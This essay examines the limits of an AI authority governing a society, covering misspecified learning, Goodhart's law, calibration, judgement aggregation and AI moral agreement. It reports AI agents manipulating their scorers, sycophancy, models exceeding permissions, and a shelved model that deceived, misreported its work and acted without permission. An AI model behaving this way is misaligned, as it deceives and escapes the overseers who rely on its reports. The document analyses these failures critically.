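A governor that could gather a society's knowledge and predict its reactions might still keep making the same mistake, because it can only correct errors it has some way of noticing. More data can make a learner more confident in a false explanation, and more skill can make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Newer AI models make fewer errors than older ones on many tests, but some kinds of error persist. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that was worse in some respects than its predecessor.

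### A wrong model that more data does not repair

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating beliefs with evidence. A learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list, then raises the probability of those that made the evidence likely. Enough evidence will normally single out the true hypothesis if it is on the list. If it isn't, the learner has to divide all of its confidence among false ones.

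Suppose an AI authority is looking for the source of a stomach illness in a city with two waterworks. It considers only two explanations, contamination at the eastern waterworks or at the western one, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It expects 80% of patients to live in the east if the eastern waterworks is contaminated, and only 20% if the western one is. The real cause is contaminated food from a market in the east that draws customers from the whole city, so 60% of patients live in the east.

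Each eastern patient is four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and each western patient is four times as likely under the second. After $e$ eastern and $w$ western patients, the odds in favour of the eastern waterworks are $4^{e-w}$ to 1.

| Patients so far | From the east | From the west | Odds that the eastern waterworks is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
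| 50 | 30 | 20 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | about 1 trillion to 1 |

The authority closes the eastern waterworks with almost complete confidence, and people keep falling ill.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under certain conditions, belief concentrates on whichever available hypotheses are closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_0(x)$ is the true probability of an observation $x$ and $p_\theta(x)$ is its probability under hypothesis $\theta$, the divergence is

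$$D(\theta)=\sum_x p_0(x)\ln\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

This distance is about 0.10 for the eastern waterworks and 0.38 for the western one, so the governor's belief moves to the eastern one. But the closest false hypothesis can still recommend a useless action.

The authority's beliefs may also never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that a learner can end up with more than one hypothesis, and that their probabilities may never converge to fixed values. If exactly half the patients lived in the east, neither waterworks would be the better explanation. But more than a third of the time, chance would put one side at least ten patients ahead among the first 100, and the authority would then give odds of at least a million to one that its answer was right. Later patients could reverse the lead and make the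 authority just as sure of the opposite answer.

A capable authority could catch the original mistake by checking whether its favourite hypothesis fits the data. If the eastern waterworks were to blame, the chance that 60 or fewer of 100 patients would live in the east would be less than 1 in 250,000. This check fails when a false hypothesis fits well. If 80% of the market's customers lived in the east, patients' addresses would look exactly as the waterworks hypothesis predicts. The authority would then need other evidence, such as what the patients had eaten.

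Bervoets, Faure and Renou also identify a way that departing from Bayes' rule can help a learner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. The theorems apply only loosely to today's AI systems, which don't work from a fixed list of hypotheses and can suggest explanations that nobody gave them. But their training can still make a true explanation seem too unlikely to investigate. For example, an AI system that had learned medicine from the journals of 1980 would have had little reason to look for bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers.

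### When a measure parts from the goal

A governor can understand the world correctly and still pursue the wrong thing. Governments often can't measure what they want, so they use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The more common, broader version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

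Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to shorten the average wait for surgery. The first extra £1 million spent on operating theatres cuts the wait by 10 days, the second by 5, the third by about 3.3 and the fourth by 2.5. The system can also pay for stricter referral rules, which cut the average by 3 days per million because they keep difficult patients off the list. With £3 million, it spends everything on theatres, and patients benefit. With £10 million, it spends £3 million on theatres and £7 million on stricter referral rules. The average wait falls by about 39 days, but 21 of those days come from excluding patients.

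A ministry that tried the system on a small budget would have found nothing wrong, because the system can at first raise the measure by making real improvements. The measure stops tracking the goal only after the system has used up the best of these, and a more powerful system may reach that point sooner. In tests, AI agents have sometimes tried to manipulate the program that scores them instead of doing the task.

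A proxy can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. Suppose a system estimates how much better than average each of 1,000 policies would be, and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the true benefits and the errors in the estimates are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, the chosen policy's true benefit will on average be only half its estimate, because the policy with the highest estimate has usually been overestimated. But it will still be far better than a typical policy, and a search through a million policies would find a better one. The danger is much greater when a system can raise its score by doing harm, as with the referral rules.

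### Training that rewards approval

When developers reward the answers human raters prefer, approval becomes the proxy. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will make a system more likely to tell people what they want to hear, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

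Suppose a finance minister wrongly believes that a tax cut will pay for itself, and asks an AI collective whether it will. If every system in the collective tends to agree with the view suggested by the question's wording, a vote among them will only strengthen the minister's mistake. An opposition politician who doubted the tax cut might be told that it won't pay for itself. Officials could test for this bias by asking the question both ways, but a minister who liked the first answer would have little reason to request the test.

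*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that some kinds of incompetence are a reason to worry more about AI, because they come from what training rewarded. A system may flatter a minister about a tax cut even though it can accurately estimate the effect on revenue. Greater ability might make it better at predicting what the minister wants to hear, so ability alone would not remove the fault.

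Training can also reward overconfidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a system should always guess, even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the system's expected score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice test, but less well after further training that included human feedback. That model is now old, but Douven's 2026 forecasting test suggests the problem persists. The average forecast of the fifteen models he tested did worse than always saying 50%, which well-calibrated forecasts would not do in the long run.

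Poor calibration would lead a government to repeat the same error of judgement. Suppose the government gives each of several old dams a 99% chance of surviving a storm, when such dams survive only 90% of the time. Most of the dams would survive, as predicted, but the government would order too few evacuations in storm after storm.

### Conditions unlike the past

A system can also be accurate under the conditions it learned from and fail when they change. Suppose an AI system plans a region's electricity supply from 20 years of records in which every winter was mild. Then a severe freeze raises demand and disables the gas equipment that power stations depend on. A freeze did both in Texas in February 2021, and millions of people lost power.

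The system might have gone all 7,300 days without a serious mistake. Its records would show that cold weather raises demand, but not that extreme cold can reduce supply. Even after getting one freeze wrong, it might make the same mistake in the next. A week of extreme cold adds only seven days to the records, about 0.1% of the total, so a system trained to minimise its average error could gain very little by changing its plans.

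Engineers can give those seven days more weight, as a good planner would, but they can't do the same for an emergency that has never happened. They can invent scenarios and test the system on them, but how good those tests are depends on whether anyone thinks of the right scenario.

### Results that arrive late, once or never

Suppose an authority revises the school curriculum every year but must wait 20 years to see how pupils' working lives turn out. It will make 20 revisions before the first result arrives, and if they all rest on the same false assumption, 20 years of pupils will have had a worse education. Even then, the authority will struggle to separate the effect of the curriculum from everything else that changed. Some choices, such as whether to adopt another country's currency, may come up only once, so even a clear result arrives too late to improve the decision.

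Other decisions prevent the governor from learning that they were wrong. Suppose a government admits seasonal workers from 100 districts, and workers from every district have a 10% chance of overstaying their visas. An AI authority tries ten workers from each district and permanently bars any district from which three or more overstay. About seven districts will be barred by chance. Because nobody from those districts can come again, the authority will never learn that their workers are no more likely to overstay than anyone else.

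If luck makes a district look better than it is, the authority keeps admitting its workers, and later results correct its opinion. Only the overly harsh judgments last, because the authority bars those districts and gets no new results from them. The errors began as random, but the authority's rule made them systematic. It could correct them by admitting a few workers from each barred district, but it would have to accept some risk.

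In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study a learner whose model may be wrong. The learner repeatedly acts, observes the consequence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They note that its actions sometimes never settle. A government that learns this way might alternate between two bad policies because the results of each make the other look better.

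When results are hard to check, people may also believe they have solved a problem when they haven't. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a worry from a writer named Wentworth that early advanced AI might fail to make stronger AI safe but convince people that it had succeeded. Similarly, if everyone believed a flawed design for storing nuclear waste was sound, engineers might copy it at every new site.

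### Must a superintelligence fail in order to learn?

Designers might be able to fix many of these faults one at a time. A more general argument holds that mistakes will continue at every level of ability, because knowing facts about a task is different from knowing how to do it. People learn practical skills largely by trying, failing and adjusting. A system that had mastered everything humans can do would move on to harder problems, with no recorded failures to learn from. It would also have more power, so its failures could do more damage. An authority still learning how to cool the planet, for example, could ruin harvests on several continents.

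Suppose an AI authority reduces the rate of mistakes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but each of its decisions affects 1,000 times as many people. If a mistake harms everyone it affects, the expected number of people harmed per decision rises tenfold. A fallible superintelligence could still be dangerous, because it might easily outwit humanity and also kill people by accident.

The opposing view is that mistakes would almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because good simulations would replace trial and error. A statistical model looks for patterns in past results, while a simulation models the parts that produce them. Since all water molecules behave alike, the same few numbers can describe billions of them. A simulation may therefore need much less data than a statistical model with as many parts, and it may work better in new conditions. On this view, a superintelligence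 could simulate molecules to model cells, then use the cell models to model people, and finally societies.

Its defenders can also point out that learners don't have to make every mistake themselves. People can learn from others' failures through books, and existing records may already contain the answers to problems that nobody has solved. A learner can also make mistakes on the hardest problems and still be far superior elsewhere. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap, but humans are still far more capable than chimpanzees.

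Simulation has worked extremely well when the rules are known. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, without studying human games. It then beat the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero still learned through failure, but its lost games harmed nobody. So even if skill requires failure, people may not have to suffer from the failures.

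A society is much harder to simulate than water because citizens are not interchangeable like molecules. A simulation of a million people would need facts about their debts, families and beliefs that nobody has recorded, and any errors in the model of a person would pass into the model of the society. Running the simulation more times wouldn't supply a cause that the model leaves out. If the authority in the stomach illness example simulated both waterworks a million times, none of its simulations would include the infected market. Even on the optimistic view, a system could not safely simulate a smarter one, because simulating it would amount to building it. This would be a serious limit for a government that had to deal with other advanced AI systems.

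The argument from harder problems says that some problem will always defeat a system, but this doesn't show that the system will fail at the problems a government has to solve. An authority might run a tax system almost perfectly and never attempt something as hard as cooling the planet. The argument is stronger if people respond to each success by giving the authority a harder task and wider powers.

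A remaining objection is that a highly intelligent system would notice a repeated error and correct it. Some AI theorists call a system epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A system that always underestimated railway costs would not be efficient relative to an auditor who had noticed the pattern. A superintelligence with access to the same accounts could probably notice it too. One reply is that a system might notice its overconfidence but be unable to fix it without losing other abilities. Some very successful people, for example, are poorly calibrated.

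The objection is convincing for railway costs, where each completed line provides a clear measurement. It is much weaker for the barred districts, because the authority gets no new results from them and so has no pattern of errors to find.

### How much of a model's error is random?

A collective can reduce random error by combining answers, so its prospects depend on how much of the members' error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

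$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is how much its separate answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two smaller reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on scientific questions, general knowledge, programming and AI safety.

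Random error, or variance, made up a larger share of the total error on questions that took longer reasoning. This is partly because those questions were harder. But even when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the attempts with longer reasoning had a larger share of random error and similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones. The random share of their error fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the second result was noisy.

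A model can be more reliable than another even if a larger share of its error is random. Suppose a small model has an error of 20, with 12 from bias and 8 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 8, with 3 from bias and 5 from variance. Both kinds of error are lower in the larger model, but the share from variance is about 63%, up from 40%. Averaging 32 answers from the larger model would reduce its total error to about 3.2, nearly all of it from bias.

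Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to scientific questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. The finding about difficult questions is therefore partly good news for a collective. But averaging works only while the system is still giving advice. A government can ask 32 copies of a model about a proposed law and average their answers, but it can't average the consequences after the law passes.

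The share of each kind of error also varies greatly from task to task. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi questions, for example, most of the error was bias.

Critics dispute the broader conclusion that advanced AI is more likely to fail through accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper confuses its technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. A model that argued carefully for one wrong answer on Monday and another on Tuesday would count as incoherent, even if a reader found both arguments coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, and *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

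Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, rejects the criticism that it assumes away deliberate deception. He argues that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. That is right if the system deceives consistently, but occasional deception could add to the variance instead, and the resulting errors might look like accidents.

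The experiments are least informative about Goodhart's law. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what people intended. They believe the second gap was small in their tests, most of which had clear right answers. Where people have specified the objective badly, they worry that this gap would become the main source of error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The health ministry's waiting-time target would be an example, since a more capable system would pursue it more consistently.

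### Do errors shrink as models improve?

Some errors shrink very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test on its own models and designed it around a failure it already knew about.

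The mistakes that remain may be unfamiliar to the people who have to catch them. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different, and That's a Problem* (2025) summarises an argument by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that AI systems make entirely different kinds of mistakes from people. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, or when they are bored or tired, and institutions have had a long time to adapt. A hospital can limit a surgeon's hours, for instance, but limiting an AI system's hours would be pointless.

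An AI system can also get better in one respect and worse in another. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception in alignment tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

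Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that a model whose release the company scrapped had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times). The two results might be connected, since a model that tries harder to finish a task may also be more willing to continue without permission. This is a guess, and a single model cannot establish a general trend. The case also shows that a developer can find such faults before release and act on them.

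OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

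When an AI system in government leaves problems out of its reports, other mistakes could continue. Suppose it oversees repairs to a country's flood defences and reports that the work is complete, without mentioning that it could not test several pumps. Officials would have no reason to send an engineer, and they might approve the same type of pump in the next town.

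## Do governance questions have correct answers?

Most governance questions have correct answers only in part. How a law will affect people is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it in advance. Whether those effects are worth having is a question of value, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. Combining judgements creates a further problem, because a group's judgements can contradict each other even when each member's are consistent. In tests, AI systems match people's moral judgements well when people agree with each other, but poorly when people are divided.

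### Facts and values in one policy

Suppose a government is considering a tax of £50 on each tonne of carbon dioxide. It faces factual questions, such as how far emissions would fall and how much heating bills would rise. It also faces questions of value, such as how much a poor household's loss should count against a richer household's gain, and how much people alive today should pay to protect people not yet born.

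A single number often mixes the two. To compare future damage with present costs, economists use a discount rate, which they often calculate as

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is a forecast of how fast people will get richer. The other two terms are largely value judgements: $\delta$ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, and $\eta$ is how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer.

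Suppose $g$ is 1.5% a year and $\eta$ is 1. Then £1 million of flood damage in 100 years counts as about £226,000 today if $\delta$ is zero, and about £32,000 if $\delta$ is 2%. No improvement in climate science would close that sevenfold gap. If an AI collective recommended a tax rate without stating its $\delta$, officials might mistake a moral choice for a calculation.

Facts can settle some choices. If one version of a carbon tax reduces emissions more than another, costs every household less and is no worse in any other way, hardly anyone would favour the other version, whatever their values. Some disputes that seem moral are really about facts. Two ministers who care equally about the poor may disagree about the tax only because one of them doubts that refunds will reach poor households.

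### Three views of the value questions

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a near-infallible authority would almost always reach the true answer about what we owe to future people, even if everybody disagreed.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems willing to revise their values through reflection would be more likely than people to find such truths. In population ethics, for example, totalism judges a population by its total welfare, so it can favour a vast number of lives barely worth living. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold, so they might judge the same population to be worse than no population at all. An authority that chose the wrong theory could make an enormous mistake even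 if it did every calculation correctly.

A false theory of population ethics seems hard to detect because it may never conflict with measurements, as a wrong forecast of emissions eventually does. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI system is better at philosophy than the best humans. Their answers could show that the system argues well, but not that its conclusions are correct, since philosophers who argue well still reach opposite conclusions.

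Another view is that the right answer depends on what the people concerned would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully. A near-infallible authority would then almost always predict correctly what they would want. This makes governance questions partly factual, and researchers can gather some evidence about them. In a deliberative poll, for instance, researchers survey a representative sample of citizens about an issue before and after the citizens study and discuss it.

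But reflection may not have a single result. If residents end up supporting a carbon tax when they hear the case for it first, and opposing it when they hear the case against it first, there may be no fact about what they "really" want. People might also keep disagreeing however long they reflected. An authority could predict all of this perfectly and still have to choose whose conclusions to follow.

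On a third view, there is no correct answer beyond what a fair procedure produces. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) take a similar position on the will of the people. They argue that it doesn't exist independently of the procedures people use to represent it, and that polls, assemblies and AI summaries all build in assumptions about what counts as representative. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to guide discussion but not to make binding decisions.

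In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews one voter and then decides who will govern. On the view that only the procedure matters, Multivac's accuracy is irrelevant, because predicting a referendum's result is not the same as holding the referendum. "Near-infallible" could then describe how accurately a system counts votes, but not how wise the result is. Most people who hold this view also want limits, such as a ban on voting to enslave a minority, and those limits are difficult to justify without appealing to something beyond the procedure.

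### Acting under moral uncertainty

A government can't wait for philosophers to agree before deciding on a lockdown. Suppose an authority gives a 60% probability to the moral view that saving lives comes first, and 40% to the view that confining healthy people is a serious wrong. It gives each of three options a score out of ten under each view, then weights the scores by those probabilities.

| Option | Lives first | Liberty first | Weighted score |
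|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Limited restrictions | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No restrictions | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Following only the more probable view would lead to a strict lockdown, while limited restrictions have the highest weighted score. But weighting the scores this way makes sense only if a point is worth the same on both views. If the stakes on the liberty view were ten times as high, its scores would be 0, 80 and 100, and having no restrictions would win by 40 to 36.8. It is unclear what evidence could show how much a point on one view is worth on the other.

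Bentham's Bulldog proposes a different method in case there are no moral facts. An AI system would decide as if a parliament of moral theories were voting, with each theory's seats proportional to the support it would have among people after ideal reflection. In one illustration, totalists hold 50% of the seats, critical-level theorists 20%, and supporters of a person-affecting view 30%. On a person-affecting view, creating extra happy people is not in itself an improvement. This method avoids the exchange rate, but the totalists could block any proposal, so the outcome would depend heavily on the rules for bargaining and breaking ties.

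Moral uncertainty also limits how reliable an authority could claim to be. If a well-calibrated authority gives its preferred moral theory a 60% chance of being true, it has a 40% chance of being wrong about the theory, and that error would affect every decision on which the theories disagree. The authority could make disasters less likely by choosing compromises that no plausible theory condemns, but it could hardly claim to be right 99.9% of the time.

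### How consistent judges can form an inconsistent group

Combining the judgments of several good judges adds another problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
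|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a court's majority verdicts contradict the law even though each judge applies it correctly. Suppose the law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can find that there was a valid contract, and a majority that the defendant broke it, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. The defendant then loses if the court votes only on the two premises and applies the law to the results, but wins if it votes only on liability.

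Voting on the premises can even commit a group to a decision that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. But each claim has majority support, so voting on the premises would commit them to buying the guard.

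Numerical estimates can conflict in the same way. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's workforce, its output per worker and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates of 26 million workers and €106,000 per worker imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging doesn't produce consistent figures either.

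List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of at least two judges who consider two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The group's judgements must be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No rule can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

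- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of individually rational judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which judge holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on the judges' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The designer of an AI collective therefore has to give something up.

| What to give up | What the collective would do | Cost |
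|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Rely on the members' views being similar enough | It fails when they aren't |
| Anonymity | Let one system decide | The others no longer act as a check on it |
| Systematicity | Vote on premises and derive the conclusion | Someone must choose the premises, and members may reject the conclusion |
| Completeness | Require a very large majority | Many questions get no answer |

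To guarantee consistency on $k$ propositions, the rule that List and Pettit describe accepts a proposition only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of the group supports it. With ten propositions and fifteen AI systems, at least fourteen would have to agree for the collective to accept any of them. The two remaining options are to accept contradictions or to refuse to accept what follows from the group's own views, and either would make the collective's advice hard to use.

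The theorem applies to AI judges as well as human ones because its proof makes no assumption about who holds the judgements. Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case of the problem. AI systems that tend to agree will run into the dilemma less often.

The theorem doesn't imply that contradictions will be common. Suppose three judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and both premises are true. They will face the dilemma in about 13% of such cases. Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. In this example, voting on the premises gives the right verdict about 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. But if the contract is valid and there was no breach, voting on the conclusion is right about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for voting on the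 premises.

Voting on premises also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 1, who believes that the contract was valid but that the defendant did not break it, can prevent a finding of liability by voting that the contract was invalid. Dietrich and List proved that this kind of manipulation is sometimes possible whenever the verdict on one question depends on answers to another. An AI system with a stake in the final decision, perhaps because its training rewarded a particular outcome, could do the same.

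More judges can help when the questions have true answers. Dietrich and List proved a version of Condorcet's theorem in which the median judgement on every linked question becomes almost certain to be correct as a group of competent, independent judges grows. The contradictions then disappear too, because true answers are consistent with each other. Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic. The theorem also doesn't help with a premise such as "the tax is fair to drivers" if no fact makes it true or false.

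### Arrow's theorem

Governments often need to rank options as well as accept or reject claims. Suppose three advisers rank a carbon tax, regulation and subsidies for clean energy. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers regulation, then subsidies, then the tax. The third prefers subsidies, then the tax, then regulation. Two of the three prefer the tax to regulation, two prefer regulation to subsidies, and two prefer subsidies to the tax. Whichever option the government picks, a majority prefers another, so the majority's preferences don't identify a best option.

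In the early 1950s, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends far beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule for turning their rankings into one overall ranking can meet all four conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any coherent individual rankings.
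- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no one person's strict preferences always decide the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

A designer could drop unrestricted domain if the options lie along a line. If the options are tax rates of £20, £50 and £100 a tonne, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle and the median person's favourite wins. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that rankings can't fit this pattern if they produce a majority cycle, as the three advisers' rankings do. Even people who agree on how to order tax rates along a line may stop fitting the pattern when they must also decide how to spend the revenue.

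Giving up independence allows scoring rules, but then an option that cannot win may change which option does. Suppose five advisers give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank the tax first, regulation second and subsidies third, and two rank regulation first, subsidies second and the tax third. Regulation wins with seven points, the tax gets six and subsidies get two. If the minister removes subsidies from the list, the tax beats regulation by three votes to two. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result.

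The other conditions are harder to abandon. Dropping non-dictatorship means following one adviser whatever the rest prefer, and dropping weak Pareto means the group may reject an option that everyone prefers. A designer could instead accept cycles, but then the order of the votes may determine the winner. Asking people how strongly they feel, as well as how they rank the options, avoids Arrow's theorem, but it requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. That is much like finding an exchange rate between moral theories.

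Even a highly intelligent AI system that knew every citizen's ranking perfectly would have to choose a rule for combining the rankings, and Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule.

Arrow's theorem matters less when a question has a correct answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats AI agents' proposed solutions as preferences and infers from the theorem that no optimal way of choosing between them exists. That doesn't follow for a maths problem, because researchers can compare voting rules by how often they select the correct solution, and a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions might do very well. They can't compare rules this way for a choice between nurseries and hospices unless they first agree on what would make the choice correct.

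### Do AI systems agree with people on moral questions?

On clear cases, AI systems agree closely with people and even more closely with one another. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to human annotators and to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. The three models agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more than the human annotators did (88%).

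The judges' reasons differed more than their verdicts. For everyday moral questions, the researchers compared pairs of judges, counting the principles that at least one judge had chosen and measuring what share both had chosen. This overlap was 69% between leading models, 42% between people, and 35% between people and models, including some smaller models. So models gave unusually similar reasons, but they differed from people partly because people differ among themselves. The questions were short, and the researchers didn't choose them for being controversial, so the results are weak evidence of how much judges would agree about a disputed law.

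AI models match human moral judgments less closely when people disagree with each other. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger et al., 2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the share of commenters who found each action acceptable with the share of model answers that did. Across all the dilemmas, the average difference was 22 percentage points for a panel of different models and 25 points for the best single models. Where commenters were almost evenly split, the panel was off by about 30 points, often because models kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

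The models also appealed to fewer values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Giving the models ages, genders and other traits to imitate did not improve the match with people, but prompting them with values that people had used on similar topics improved it considerably. The people in the study were Reddit commenters, who are not a cross-section of any public, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But the study gives reason not to treat a panel of models as a substitute for a panel of citizens.

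Models also disagree with each other on some hard questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five gave the same verdict on 79. Agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, but a low figure was inevitable because Madur selected those cases because the models disagreed on them. When the models reasoned for longer, the average number of model pairs that agreed on these cases rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but the increase was too uncertain to establish a real effect.

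Other evidence suggests that models' moral views are less stable than their agreement on easy cases implies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgements match people's well in some languages and poorly in others, so a bilingual country might get different advice depending on which language its officials used. Research reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people can rate AI moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also found gaps between the principles models state and their verdicts on particular cases. Persuasive advice could therefore be inconsistent in ways a single conversation would not reveal.

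One response to disagreement is to manufacture a consensus. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that merges several models' moral scores into one reference and then adjusts the models that consistently differ from it. This would make a collective more coherent, but if a model that differed was the only one to give weight to an overlooked group's interests, the adjustment would remove that objection.

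### When AI shapes the values it is meant to serve

An authority that aims to give people what they want faces a further problem if its advice changes what they want. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, argues that matching AI to human values makes sense only if those values are at least partly independent of AI. If AI systems supply most of the news, advice and arguments that people use to form their opinions, a system that matches those opinions is partly "aligning with itself".

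Suppose half of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre. An AI authority favours the ban, and each year its advice persuades a tenth of the remaining opponents. After five years, support is about 70%, and the authority can truthfully report that it is doing what most people want. If it had opposed the ban and been equally persuasive, support would have fallen to about 30%, and it could have made the same claim. The fact that most people agree with the authority is therefore not evidence that it chose well.

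Wihbey adds that AI systems learn from records of the past, while democratic debate often brings out preferences that nobody had expressed before. He calls this mismatch "epistemic anachronism". For example, a system trained on the opinions of people who had only known a city full of cars might base its advice on those opinions, making residents less likely to develop new ones. He proposes building AI systems that acknowledge how incomplete their knowledge of human values is, and reserving some areas of public deliberation for humans.

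Governments probably can't avoid this circularity entirely. Parents, schools, newspapers and politicians all shape what people want, so an authority can't find preferences that nobody has influenced. Influence isn't always harmful. If residents change their minds because the authority shows them accurate figures on air pollution, their new opinion may be a better guide to their interests than the old one. The circularity is most worrying when one source influences nearly everyone and also measures the result.

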